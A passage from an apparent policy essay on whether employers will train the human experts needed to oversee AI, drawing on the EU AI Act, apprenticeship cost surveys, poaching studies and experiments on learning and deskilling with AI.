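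A court can make a firm pay only if someone discovers the harm, traces it to the firm and sues while the firm still has money. A badly drafted clause may go unnoticed for ten years. Liability also encourages firms to avoid harm in the cheapest way, which may be a more accurate AI or an automated check, so it creates demand for human overseers only where people are the best way to prevent errors.

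The European Union's AI Act directly requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

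The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. This comes close to a legal requirement to employ overseers, but it does not require any organisation to train them, since a bank, for example, can comply by hiring someone another bank trained.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says the Annex III systems include those for employment decisions, education and credit, and were originally due to comply in August 2026. Lawmakers postponed that date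 mainly because the technical standards were not ready. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, Cooley gives a date of 2 August 2030. The amendments also softened a separate duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI, but they left the wording on competent overseers unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

The Act's effect on training will depend on how strictly regulators interpret "competence". IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes companies that assume an organisational chart proves they have human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that traditional compliance tests cannot easily check whether oversight is effective. A regulator can much more easily confirm that a bank has appointed someone to review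 loan decisions than find out whether that person would notice a bad one. The Act's high-risk categories also leave out ordinary contract drafting and most programming, where much of the concern about junior work began.

American rules on AI audits apply to the companies that develop the most capable AI. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), reports that a law Illinois adopted in July 2026 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, and that no other state had such a requirement. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made a voluntary agreement with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

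Both measures create work for people who can examine a developer's safety practices, but few companies are large enough to need such people. The measures do nothing directly for lawyers who check AI drafts or doctors who check AI diagnoses. An annual audit could still support some training, because an audit firm can plan its hiring around work that it expects every year. Whether the firm will employ juniors depends on how much of the audit AI can do.

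### The market for expert evaluators

AI companies already pay many professionals to judge AI output, usually through intermediaries such as Mercor and Surge AI. These intermediaries find doctors, lawyers, bankers and programmers to write difficult questions, grade answers and explain what is wrong with them. Mercor said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 contractors, who together earned over $1.5 million a day at an average of more than $85 an hour. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024.

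At $85 an hour, $1.5 million a day buys about 17,600 hours of work, enough for about 2,200 people to work eight-hour days or for each of the 30,000 contractors to work about 35 minutes. Most contractors must therefore do this work occasionally, alongside another job or between jobs. It pays well by the hour but does not offer the steady income that would persuade someone to spend years learning a profession.

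These companies mostly select people who are already trained. They look for degrees, professional experience and good results in an interview or a test, and they teach contractors how to apply a grading guide. A young lawyer might learn something from grading hundreds of AI answers, especially if a more experienced colleague reviewed the grades, but she would not see what happened to a client who relied on an answer. The intermediary also has little reason to pay for years of mentoring when it can hire someone already mentored elsewhere.

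Most of this work also differs from oversight. Evaluators' grades help a developer improve or test a model, but the contracts and diagnoses that customers later use are checked by someone else or by nobody, and the evaluators are not responsible for them. High pay for evaluators therefore shows that AI companies value expert judgement now, but it is weak evidence of how many overseers law firms and hospitals will want in ten years. Paying evaluators is also the clearest current example of the Codifier's Curse, because the examples they produce will help AI do the experts' work.

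### Fellowships in AI safety

Fellowships in AI safety research do train people. MATS, a research programme based in Berkeley, matches each fellow with an experienced researcher who supervises a project. It planned for 120 fellows in the summer of 2026, each with a stipend of $15,000 for about twelve weeks. In late 2024, Anthropic announced a fellowship for 10 to 15 people at $2,100 a week. It later advertised four-month places at $3,850 a week, equivalent to about $200,000 a year.

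The fellows do not need savings or a loan because others pay for their training. At MATS, the money comes largely from philanthropic donors, who do not need to recover it from a fellow's later work. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to pay, since working with fellows for several months helps it decide whom to hire. This resembles Acemoglu and Pischke's explanation of why firms pay for general skills, although fellows who publish their research also show rival companies what they can do.

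The programmes are small and selective, and many of the people they accept are already capable programmers or researchers. They may help to supply the auditors that Illinois will require, because studying how AI models fail is similar to examining a developer's safety practices. They do not teach anyone to recognise a bad contract or a mistaken diagnosis, and nobody has set up a comparable system of paid places in law or medicine to train overseers for AI. Governments have long funded training posts in medicine, but they created them to supply doctors.

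## Company records from before AI on training costs and poaching

Becker's theory implies that firms will not pay for general training, yet some have done so for generations. The fullest records of what it costs them come from Switzerland and Germany, where many young people learn an occupation as apprentices, spending one or two days a week at a vocational school and the rest at a firm. They follow a set curriculum and take external exams, so other employers in the occupation can recognise and use their skills. Researchers in both countries have repeatedly asked firms what apprentices cost and what their work is worth.

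### What an apprentice costs

Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training (BIBB) has run seven such surveys since 1980. Wenzelmann, Schönfeld and colleagues (2026) report the latest in *Apprenticeship training or external recruitment of skilled workers*. It covers 10,797 apprentices at 3,207 firms in the 2022/23 training year, which began before ChatGPT came out.

The net cost of an apprentice is the firm's spending minus the value of the apprentice's work. Most of the spending is the apprentice's pay and benefits, which averaged €15,808 a year. Trainers' time cost another €6,471. BIBB counts only the working time that trainers lose, so a colleague who spends ten hours with an apprentice and gets 10 per cent less of their own work done in that time costs the firm one hour. Equipment, fees and other items brought total spending to €26,210.

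BIBB values an apprentice's work at what the firm would have paid another employee to do it. It uses an unskilled or semi-skilled worker's wage for simple tasks and a skilled worker's wage for skilled tasks. It adjusts the value of skilled tasks for performance, so an hour's work by an apprentice who is half as productive as a skilled worker counts as half an hour. The work came to €18,124 a year, which left the average firm with a net cost of €8,086.

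This average hides a wide spread. About 26 per cent of apprentices produced more than they cost, while 16 per cent cost their firms over €20,000 a year. The net cost also falls quickly as apprentices learn, as the figures for three-year occupations show:

| Year of training | Spending | Value of work | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | €27,250 | €15,433 | €11,818 |
| Second | €26,339 | €18,764 | €7,575 |
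| Third | €27,623 | €24,089 | €3,534 |

The value of the apprentices' work is the least certain part because it depends on trainers' ratings of their performance. IZA World of Labor's *Evaluating apprenticeship training programs for firms* warns that such ratings always contain some noise.

### Why many Swiss firms break even

On average, Swiss firms gain more from apprentices' work than they spend on them. *Firm-sponsored Training and Poaching Externalities in Regional Labor Markets* (Muehlemann, 2008) gives figures for 2004, when firms spent 4.7 billion francs on apprentices and received work worth 5.2 billion. Only about a third of apprenticeships ended with a net cost to the firm. Most Swiss firms' willingness to train is therefore easy to explain, because apprentices pay for their training through their work, as Becker expected.

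Dionisius, Muehlemann and colleagues (2008), in *Cost and Benefit of Apprenticeship Training*, compared Germany and Switzerland. They found that much of the difference in net training costs arises because Swiss firms give apprentices more productive work and pay them less relative to skilled workers. In Germany, firms with a separate training workshop have twice the net cost of firms without one, and two-thirds of that gap comes from productive work their apprentices don't do.

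Muehlemann argues that Swiss firms take this approach because they cannot count on keeping the people they train. Only 37 per cent of Swiss apprentices were still at the firm that trained them a year after finishing, compared with 53 per cent in Germany in 2007. A firm that expects to lose most of its apprentices has to break even on their training before they leave. The causation may also run the other way, since a firm that has already broken even has less reason to persuade apprentices to stay.

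Similar differences appear within Germany. In *Why Do Firms Train Apprentices?*, Mohrenweiser and Zwick (2008) studied how the mix of apprentices affected firms' performance and found that apprentices in trade, commercial, craft and construction occupations covered their costs immediately, while those in manufacturing paid off only later. Firms were investing where skills were more specialised and breaking even where skills were general and workers changed jobs more often. BIBB's accounts show a net cost of €7,237 a year even in commercial occupations, though this is the lowest of the three groups it compares.

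Even the same trade can cost very different amounts to teach. The Gatsby Foundation (2025) funded case studies that used a method based on BIBB's to compare similar employers in several countries. According to FE News, training a heating and ventilation engineer cost the English employer about £35,500 more than the apprentice's work was worth. The German employer lost about £14,200, while the Austrian employer gained about £9,000. The study covered one firm per occupation in each country, so these figures are not estimates of national averages.

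### What happens if simple tasks lose their value

BIBB's figures can give a rough idea of how AI might change these accounts. Simple tasks contribute €7,045 of the €18,124. BIBB values them at what the firm would otherwise pay another employee to do them, so if AI did them for almost nothing, they would be worth almost nothing. The average net cost would then rise from €8,086 to €15,131. If AI also halved the value of apprentices' skilled work, the net cost would exceed €20,000.

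The loss would be much smaller if apprentices could do skilled work instead. They spent an average of 38 days a year on simple tasks and 65 on skilled ones, so a day of simple work was worth about €185 and a day of skilled work about €164. Skilled work was worth less per day because apprentices are slower at it. Moving all 38 days to skilled work would raise the net cost by only about €800. Firms had already been moving in this direction, since five years earlier apprentices spent 45 days on simple tasks and 50 on skilled ones.

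When AI takes over juniors' simple work, the cost to the firm depends mostly on whether the juniors can do harder work that AI cannot. They are least likely to be able to in their first year, when they know little and the firm's net cost of training them is already highest. They are also less likely to be able to in an office than in a trade such as plumbing, where AI cannot easily do either the simple or the harder tasks.

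These apprenticeships typically last two to three and a half years, and most people start them as teenagers. Training an overseer in law or medicine takes longer, and both the trainers and the trainees are paid more. Nobody has comparable accounts for such careers. Even in Switzerland, there has been no cost-benefit analysis of higher-level vocational training, according to the government's website for small businesses. The surveys show that firms will pay something for general training, but not how much a law firm would pay to train an overseer.

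### How firms recover the cost

A German firm that keeps its apprentices saves the cost of hiring from outside. Wenzelmann and colleagues estimate this cost at €13,689 per skilled worker, made up of €1,577 to find the person, €7,643 for further training and €4,468 for lower output at the start. The saving equals about 59 per cent of the net cost of a three-year apprenticeship. But only 62 per cent of apprentices were still at the firm a year after finishing, so the expected saving is nearer 36 per cent. The firm has to recover the rest of the net cost through other gains, such as avoiding a long vacancy or paying trained workers less than they produce.

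Acemoglu and Pischke tested the last possibility in *Why Do Firms Train?*, the 1998 paper that set out their theory of hidden ability. In that theory, other employers suspect that anyone who leaves a firm is one of its weaker workers. Germany's compulsory military service at the time gave them a useful comparison, because employers knew that a young man who had been drafted left his firm for a reason unrelated to how good a worker he was.

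Acemoglu and Pischke found that the conscripts later earned more than other apprentices who left and more than those who stayed. The theory predicts both results, the second because firms were underpaying the stayers. If the firms had mainly taught firm-specific skills, the conscripts would have lost the benefit by leaving and earned less than the stayers. The comparison is imperfect because the army rejected men in poor health, but it is good evidence that firms paid for general skills because they knew more about their apprentices than rival firms did.

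Later records support part of this account. Stockinger and Zwick (2017), in *Apprentice Poaching in Regional Labor Markets*, found that German apprentices who left straight after training had earned about 2 per cent less while training than those who stayed, so firms do seem to keep the better ones.

Acemoglu and Pischke's model also has two possible outcomes for the same economy. If few people quit, employers are suspicious of those who do, so outside offers are low, few people want to leave, and firms can afford to train. If many people quit, employers can infer little about a person's ability from their leaving, so outside offers are better and firms train less. German apprenticeships resemble the first case, while American professional firms, where people change jobs often, may be closer to the second.

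In Germany, a scarcity of skilled workers has not led more firms to train apprentices. Between 2012/13 and 2022/23, the cost of hiring a skilled worker rose by 65 per cent and the net cost of an apprentice by 28 per cent, which should have made training more attractive. The share of training firms that wanted to keep all their apprentices rose from about half to 73 per cent. Yet the share of all firms that trained anyone fell from 24.1 per cent in 2007 to 18.9 per cent in 2022, partly because there were too few applicants. Among training firms, 23 per cent could not fill all their places. The smallest firms, whose net costs had risen by 77 per cent since 2007, account for most of the decline.

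### Free courses at temporary-help agencies

Training at American temporary-help agencies is harder to explain with Becker's theory, because their workers come and go quickly. In *Why Do Temporary Help Firms Provide Free General Skills Training?*, Autor (2001) found that most agencies offered free courses in general computer skills without requiring people to stay in return.

Autor's explanation is that the courses sort people by ability. Able workers choose an agency that trains because they expect to learn quickly and move on to better pay, while less able workers expect to gain little and go elsewhere. The agency also learns which workers are good before anyone else does. It in effect sells this information to its clients, and for a short time it can pay trained workers less than they are worth. In survey data on agencies' pay and training, agencies that trained paid lower wages afterwards,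 although they attracted abler workers.

Autor reports that competition between agencies raised both wages and training. The German theory would suggest the opposite, but here agencies use training to attract workers and have to offer more of it when rivals do the same.

A firm might offer a course in checking AI work for similar reasons, and by planting errors it would quickly learn who was good at it. But many of the agencies' courses were computer tutorials that cost little per person. The profit from knowing a worker's ability slightly sooner than other employers could pay for a tutorial, but hardly for years of a senior lawyer's time.

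### Training where rivals are close by

If firms train less because they fear losing people, they should train least where they have many rivals nearby. Muehlemann tested this with surveys of 7,593 Swiss firms from 2000 and 2004. He divided the country into 67 local labour markets, each covering the places within half an hour's drive of a main town, and counted how many firms per hectare were in the same industry.

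Where this density was 10 per cent higher, a firm was about 2.5 per cent less likely to train at all. About 30 per cent of Swiss firms train, so this would lower the share to a little over 29 per cent. Among firms that did train, the number of apprentices was lower by less than 1 per cent. Rivals seem to have a much larger effect on whether a firm trains than on how many apprentices it takes on.

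Muehlemann and Wolter (2011), in *Firm-sponsored training and poaching externalities in regional labor markets*, added that the threat of poaching matters only if training costs the employer money overall. A firm that breaks even by the end of an apprenticeship loses nothing when the apprentice leaves. AI could stop firms from breaking even by then. The number of rivals would then start to affect their training decisions, even if rivals became no more likely to poach.

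But neither study observed any poaching. Firms in crowded areas may train less because they can hire good workers more easily, or because they have to pay apprentices more.

### How often rivals poach

Mohrenweiser, Zwick and Backes-Gellner (2019), in *Poaching and Firm-Sponsored Training*, looked for poaching directly in German employment records. They counted an apprentice as poached if the apprentice had been the best paid in a group finishing the same training at the same firm and then moved to a new employer that paid more than the training firm paid those who stayed. Being the best paid suggests that the training firm wanted to keep the apprentice.

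In records from 1999 to 2003, about 3 per cent of firms with at least two apprentices finishing in the same occupation were victims of poaching. These firms were often shrinking temporarily and could not match a rival's offer. In a 2013 version of the study, Mohrenweiser and colleagues reported that the victims took on slightly fewer apprentices afterwards, but in the published version they concluded that the victims hardly changed their training.

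Stockinger and Zwick applied the same definition to 134,602 people who completed apprenticeships. Within ten days, 10,127 of them had moved to another employer in the same occupation, but rivals had poached only 855, or 0.6 per cent of everyone who completed an apprenticeship. A 10 per cent higher density of rivals raised a firm's chance of having someone poached in a given year from about 2.6 to 2.7 per cent. Firms that lost someone to poaching did not train less in the following three years.

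They did find slightly less training in areas with more rivals, but concluded that poaching was too rare to explain it. Apprentices in these areas left more often for various reasons, and those who left were better workers than those who left firms elsewhere. A firm could therefore hire good people without training them, and was less likely to keep those it did train.

The German and Swiss results conflict less than they seem to, because both German studies include only firms that train. They leave out firms that take no apprentices for fear of poaching, and the Swiss surveys suggest that poaching mostly affects whether firms train at all. Stockinger and Zwick also acknowledge that the threat of poaching can discourage training even if poaching is uncommon.

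The definition of poaching is also much narrower than the externality in Acemoglu's and Stevens's models. It leaves out the other 9,272 people who moved immediately, although their new employers may also have paid them less than they were worth. It also leaves out everyone who moved later. By BIBB's count, only 36 per cent of apprentices are still at the firm that trained them five years after finishing. These later moves matter more for overseers than moves in the first ten days, because overseers may become most valuable several years after their formal training ends.

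The German studies are evidence against the idea that firms stop training once a rival has poached someone. But they cover a system in which apprentices are cheap and exams make their skills easy for other employers to see. A firm that lost €150,000 on each person it trained, rather than €25,000, might have reacted differently.

### Contracts that discourage leaving

Stockinger and Zwick point out that German firms cannot require apprentices to stay after training or to repay its cost if they leave. American employers have often used two kinds of contract to protect their spending on training. A **non-compete clause** bars a worker from joining a rival for a set period, and a **training repayment agreement** requires a worker who leaves early to pay the employer for training.

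Non-competes seem to increase training. In *Consider This* (2019), Evan Starr, an economist at the University of Maryland, compared American states that enforce them to different degrees. Going from no enforcement to average enforcement was associated with 14 per cent more training, most of it paid for by firms, in occupations where lawsuits over non-competes are common. It was also associated with about 4 per cent lower hourly pay. Stockinger and Zwick note that in an earlier version of this work, the link with training appeared mainly in occupations with highly educated, well-paid workers, whose work is most like overseeing AI.

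When workers learn of a noncompete clause also matters. Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara surveyed more than 11,000 American workers for *Noncompete Agreements in the US Labor Force* (2021) and found that about 18 per cent were bound by a noncompete. Those who had learned of the clause before accepting the job had higher pay and more training than workers without one. Those who learned of it only afterwards had neither advantage. By then, any who had turned down other offers had little bargaining power left.

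The extra training that non-competes encourage is not necessarily a gain overall, because they also keep people out of jobs where they would be more productive and can make it harder for new firms to find staff. This could be a serious problem for AI oversight, since firms that need someone to check AI work might be unable to hire people who already know how.

A repayment agreement restricts workers less, since they can leave by paying. It resembles the fee for quitting in Moen and Rosen's model. It is also a kind of loan that the firm forgives if the worker stays, so it could help trainees who have no savings. Mitchell Hoffman and Stephen Burks studied two such agreements at a large American trucking company in *Training Contracts, Employee Turnover, and the Returns from Firm-sponsored General Training* (2017). The company taught people to drive trucks and charged those who left too soon.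 The agreements reduced quitting, especially among drivers who were close to the end of the period covered. In the economists' simulations, the agreements made training more profitable for the company and left the drivers worse off than with no agreement.

In practice, the fee may have little to do with what the training was worth. The employer usually sets it, and a worker may owe thousands of dollars after a few weeks of ordinary induction. In a 2022 lawsuit, a dog groomer accused the retailer PetSmart of demanding $5,500 for training and tools after she left. For an overseer, even a fee that reflected the real cost of the training could be too large to enforce. A firm that lost $50,000 a year on a trainee for three years would need the trainee to owe $150,000 when the training ended.

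American law on both contracts depends largely on the state. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a national ban on most non-competes in April 2024, but a court in Texas struck it down that August before it took effect, and the Commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. California enforces almost no non-competes. Since July 2025, Florida has let employers bind some well-paid staff to non-competes for up to four years.

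Newer laws restrict repayment agreements. California bans most of those signed since 1 January 2026, with exceptions that include state-approved apprenticeship programmes, and New York adopted a law against them in December 2025. In the European Union, a 2019 directive prevents employers from charging workers for training that the law requires the employer to provide.

Law firms in most American states cannot use non-competes for their lawyers, because professional rules protect a client's freedom to follow a lawyer to a new firm. A California software company that wants to train programmers to oversee AI can generally use neither contract, unless it trains them through an approved apprenticeship.

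## Experiments and field studies on learning to judge AI work

The Swiss and German surveys put a monetary value on the time of apprentices who mostly worked without AI, so they don't show whether juniors who work with AI will learn to judge its output. Researchers have begun to test this on doctors, programmers, office workers and school pupils. Their studies bear on two premises of the argument about overseers: that catching AI's errors takes expertise, and that people acquire this expertise more slowly when they work with AI.

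### Whether experience helps people catch AI's errors

One radiology experiment directly compared experts and novices. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed that a new AI system had made the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

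| Readers | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced readers differed in accuracy by less than 3 percentage points when the AI's suggestion was right, but by almost 26 points when it was wrong. A hospital that looked only at results from ordinary cases could therefore conclude that experience hardly mattered. Even the most experienced readers misjudged more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

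The value of this experience depends on how often the AI is wrong. Assuming readers react to errors the same way however rare they are, very experienced readers would rate about 71 per cent of images correctly, and inexperienced readers about 62 per cent, if the AI was wrong 30 per cent of the time. If it was wrong 1 per cent of the time, the figures would be about 82 and 79 per cent. More accurate AI shrinks the average advantage of very experienced readers, although they still correctly rate more than twice as many of the images the AI gets wrong. Sánchez cautions that the readings had no consequences for patients and that real systems make far fewer errors, so the experiment does not measure how often radiologists are misled at work.

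AI can also mislead people by failing to flag something. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71 per cent alone and 39 per cent with the AI. The readers' professional experience did not prevent this drop.

A short course on AI may not protect people from wrong advice either. Researchers gave six written cases to 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in how AI works. Those whose AI advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped. In a separate experiment, wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert as when they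 thought it came from AI. Checking AI may therefore require many of the same skills as checking a colleague's work.

A trial by Goh and colleagues suggests that experts do not always improve on an AI's work. They gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4, now an old model, scored 92 per cent on its own. However, the trial used only six cases and did not test whether doctors could spot GPT-4's mistakes.

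Sánchez suggests why AI has helped more in finding tumours and polyps than in open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can check a flagged spot by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, overseers need the most expertise where AI gives a conclusion, as in a legal opinion, and the least where it points to something people can inspect.

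### Judging research proposals

Human experts might be unnecessary if another AI could check the work. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* using proposals for AI safety research, which have no answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

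For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores favoured that researcher's preferred proposal an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked it 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. Almost every other model was statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

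Some of the models' failures look correctable. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question.

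The human scores are also a shaky standard. Before discussion, researchers agreed 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Agreement was clearly higher, at 68 per cent, only for judgements that a researcher had discussed and felt strongly confident about. They had about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so researchers who agreed could have shared mistaken preferences.

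TASTE also has no group of novices. It is evidence that AI cannot yet replace experienced people on this task, but it does not show how long people take to learn the task, and some of the raters had been in the field for only six months.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar result for generating research ideas. The study gave AI models the literature up to 2025 from four areas of computing research, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers in the same areas published in 2026. The models fell well short, more in developing concrete approaches than in finding the directions people were pursuing. This too measures resemblance to human researchers, so a model with better ideas than theirs would score badly.

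### Learning a programming tool with AI

To find out how AI affects the development of expertise, researchers have to test what people can do without it after they have used it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. More than half had been programming for at least seven years, so they were new only to Trio.

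Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. All could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It tested the skills someone would need to check an AI-written program: finding errors in code, explaining what code did and understanding the ideas behind Trio.

The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026). Shen and Tamkin put the difference at 0.74 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI scored lower than about 77 per cent of those without it. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance.

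The gap was widest on finding errors, and Shen and Tamkin saw a likely reason: participants with AI ran into fewer errors while working. In the screen recordings, the typical participant with AI ran into one error, compared with three for the typical participant without it. Some of those errors, such as forgetting to wait for a function to finish, are hard to fix without understanding how Trio works. The experiment did not vary the number of errors separately, so this explanation is less certain than the result.

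Random assignment makes it likely that access to AI caused the lower scores. But the session lasted only about an hour, and participants earned a flat $150 and were told to work as fast as they could, so they had little reason to learn Trio beyond what the tasks required. A junior employee who would need Trio again the next week might take more care, though perhaps not under a deadline. The experiment also had no group that got help from a person, and a senior colleague who supplied the answers might lower scores just as much.

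The assistant was GPT-4o, which answered questions in a chat window. Programmers now often hand whole tasks to AI agents. Shen and Tamkin did not test agents, but they expect people to learn even less with them because users no longer have to work out what to ask.

### Tutors that give hints and tutors that give answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment in school mathematics, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a high school in Turkey (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). In four 90-minute sessions, one group practised with only textbooks and notes. Another could use GPT Base, which behaved like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton).

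During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than pupils without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. All three groups then took an exam without AI. The GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the group that had practised without AI, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as that group.

The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores and removed most of the harm, but it produced no lasting gain. An employer who judged juniors by the work they did with AI could seriously misjudge what they had learned. But the experiment covered only about 15 per cent of one term's curriculum, and teenagers practising for an exam have different motives from people learning a profession.

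AI can teach, at least over short periods. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who received hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent on mathematics problems, while those with no help improved by less than 2 per cent. The ChatGPT group also did slightly better than people with hints written by human tutors, but the difference was not statistically significant. Doing better than no help is an easier test than doing better than a lesson or a supervisor.

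### Customer-support agents who learned from AI advice

The best evidence that people can learn a job from AI comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support agents at one company who answered technical questions by chat. The company introduced an AI system that suggested replies, based partly on how its best agents had handled similar conversations. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. Because the company introduced the system in stages, the economists could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet.

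Agents with the system resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most. The most experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

Higher output with AI does not prove learning, as the study of Turkish pupils showed. But during occasional outages of the AI system, support agents who had used it for long enough still handled conversations faster than they had before they got it. They seem to have learned some of the best agents' methods from the software.

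The job itself may have helped, because an agent reads each suggestion, decides whether to send it and sees within a minute or so how the customer reacts, many times a day. A lawyer who approves a contract clause may wait years to learn whether it was sound. The agents learned to work more like the AI, whereas an overseer has to notice when the AI is wrong. The study followed people at work for months, much longer than the laboratory experiments, but people master this job far sooner than law or medicine.

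### Doctors' unaided detection after AI arrives

Experienced people may also lose skill when AI does part of their work. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez reports a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres began using AI, and in 22.4 per cent of those they performed without AI in the three months afterwards.

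The study covered 1,443 real examinations, and missed adenomas matter to patients. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so different patients, the season or some other change at the centres could account for part of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill would last.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no clear loss of skill in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

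| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Most of the apparent gain after AI use ended disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, and neither group was reliably better or worse than at the start.

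The two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less vigilant while they are using AI and recover afterwards. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and an earlier trial found that AI mainly helped with small growths. The Norwegian figures therefore could not show whether doctors had come to rely on AI for the smallest polyps.

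The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a decline. Its margins of error, roughly converted, are consistent with detection being about 5 percentage points lower after AI than before in either group, close to the 6 points lost in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

The trial lacks the comparison that matters more for trainees, with similar doctors who never used AI, so it cannot show whether AI slowed their learning. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and they might have improved in that time without AI. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues with the same weakness. In that study, unaided detection held steady overall, and only the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better faster.

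Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors trained with AI to doctors trained conventionally. The AI-trained doctors later performed better colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. Together, the colonoscopy studies are a reason to keep measuring what doctors can do without AI, but they are not yet good evidence that AI causes a lasting loss of skill.

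### Surgical trainees and robots

A trainee can also fall behind without using the new technology. For *Shadow Learning*, Beane (2019) spent two years observing surgeons and their trainees at five sites, and interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs help, so the trainee assists from the start and takes over more of the operation as the years pass. With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon can control the instruments alone from a console, and trainees spend much of the operation watching.

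Beane found that only a minority of trainees became competent with the surgical robot, using methods their hospitals discouraged or overlooked. They specialised in robotic surgery early, which left them with less general training. They also rehearsed with simulators and recordings, and found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision. This last method worked for them, but a hospital would find it hard to justify to patients.

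Like AI, the robots that Beane studied let one expert do the work without a junior's help, though the robots did not make decisions. Beane observed people long enough to see how they learned, which a quiz cannot show, but the study did not use random assignment or estimate how much skill was lost. It does show that a hospital can keep employing trainees while teaching them less. In that case, the fall in junior employment, which payroll records can measure, would understate the loss of future experts.

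### Which uses of AI preserve learning

Shen and Tamkin grouped 24 of the programmers who had AI according to how they used it. Quiz scores differed far more between these groups than between programmers with and without AI.

| How the programmers used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
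| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
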